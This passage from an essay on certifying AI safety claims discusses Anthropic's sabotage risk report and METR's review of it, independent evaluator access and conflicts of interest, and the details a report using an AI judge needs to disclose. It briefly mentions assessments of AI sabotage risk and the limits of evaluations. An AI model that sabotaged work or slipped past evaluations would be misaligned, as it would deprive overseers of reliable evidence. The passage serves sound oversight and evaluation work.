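Anthropic goes further in its risk reports, where it argues from several kinds of evidence. The sabotage section of its *Risk Report* (2026) makes several claims. The first concerns prior expectations, based on experience with earlier models and on what training rewards, and the second is the alignment assessment. The report also has a subsection on contamination. This structure is closer to what a certificate needs, because a reader can dispute each claim separately. Judge scores become one piece of evidence, and other evidence may compensate for failures the judge misses.

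Outside reviewers can examine such an argument as a whole. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed another part of the report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It objects that the argument overlooks a possible route to harm, in which AI substantially accelerates AI research before it can do all of that research itself. No judge that grades transcripts would have found this gap. METR also limits its conclusions to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, which excludes the newer Claude Mythos Preview. A certificate should state just as clearly which models it covers.

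In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Their pledges included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Such an evaluator could be the outside party that certification needs, but NPR found several obstacles, including the lack of uniform rules for what evaluators may see or must publish. Some evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which covers the conditions of an evaluation and conflicts of interest.

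One AEF-1 disclosure reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had only four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before the model's release. According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio's work differs from the medicines team's, but in the same four days a pharmacist could read only 640 conversations, at eight hours a day and three minutes each. If none of them were unsafe, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1 in 210.

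Some evaluators are getting better access. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had started work inside the company, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own staff, with exceptions that include customer data and model architecture. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may redact only narrow categories of information fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it considers the redactions excessive.

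This kind of access addresses problems that a better judge can't. Evaluators inside the company could find out how many snapshots took the same tests, whether a judge's verdicts guided training, and which transcripts nobody read. But they aren't fully independent. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Accenture, the consulting firm that became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September, also helps promote Anthropic's products to businesses.

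Evaluators are cautious about what their results mean. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it's very difficult to learn much from the results about settings other than those tested. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an association of evaluators, still counts evaluation results among the industry's best evidence on safety. Both can be right, since the best available evidence may be too weak to support a particular claim.

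### What a report has to disclose

Others can check a claim only if the report includes the details of the judge. The medicines team should publish at least the following.

| Item | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| Judge version | Model name and exact version, provider, dates of the runs, temperature and other settings, parser and decision threshold |
| Prompt | The full text, including any examples or reference answers |
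| Rubric | The definition of "unsafe", what counts as one item, and the rule for borderline cases |
| Label source | Who labelled, with what qualifications, whether they saw the verdicts, how often they agreed before discussion, and who settled disputes |
| Error rates | Sensitivity 0.90 (90 of 100; 0.83 to 0.94), specificity 0.95 (285 of 300; 0.92 to 0.97), and the same figures for each kind of failure and each target |
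| Population | Where the validation items and the graded items came from, with dates, languages and drugs, and which kinds of failure had few or no examples |
| Missing verdicts | How many, on which kinds of items, and how the team counted them |
| Intended use | Triage, comparison or support for a stated claim, and the uses that the evidence doesn't support |

A report that supports a safety claim should also disclose the rule for passing, the number of versions tested before the final one, whether the judge's verdicts guided development, and any financial ties between the evaluator and the developer. If the transcripts are confidential, the team can let an outside evaluator read them and publish the totals.

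Missing verdicts are the easiest detail to overlook. *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), a study of models that analyse the security of mobile networks, handles several other details well. It names its judge, describes what goes into the prompt, and has two judges from another model family score the same answers. If the program can't read a verdict, the study excludes the item rather than inventing a default score, but readers also need to know how many items were excluded.

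In a certification test, a few excluded items can decide the outcome. An assistant that fails exactly once in 10,000 conversations produces about three failures in 33,300. If the judge returns no verdict for 2% of the conversations, 666 are excluded, and all three failures could be among them. The pharmacists would need about 33 hours to read those 666 conversations, and the team can't make the claim until they have.
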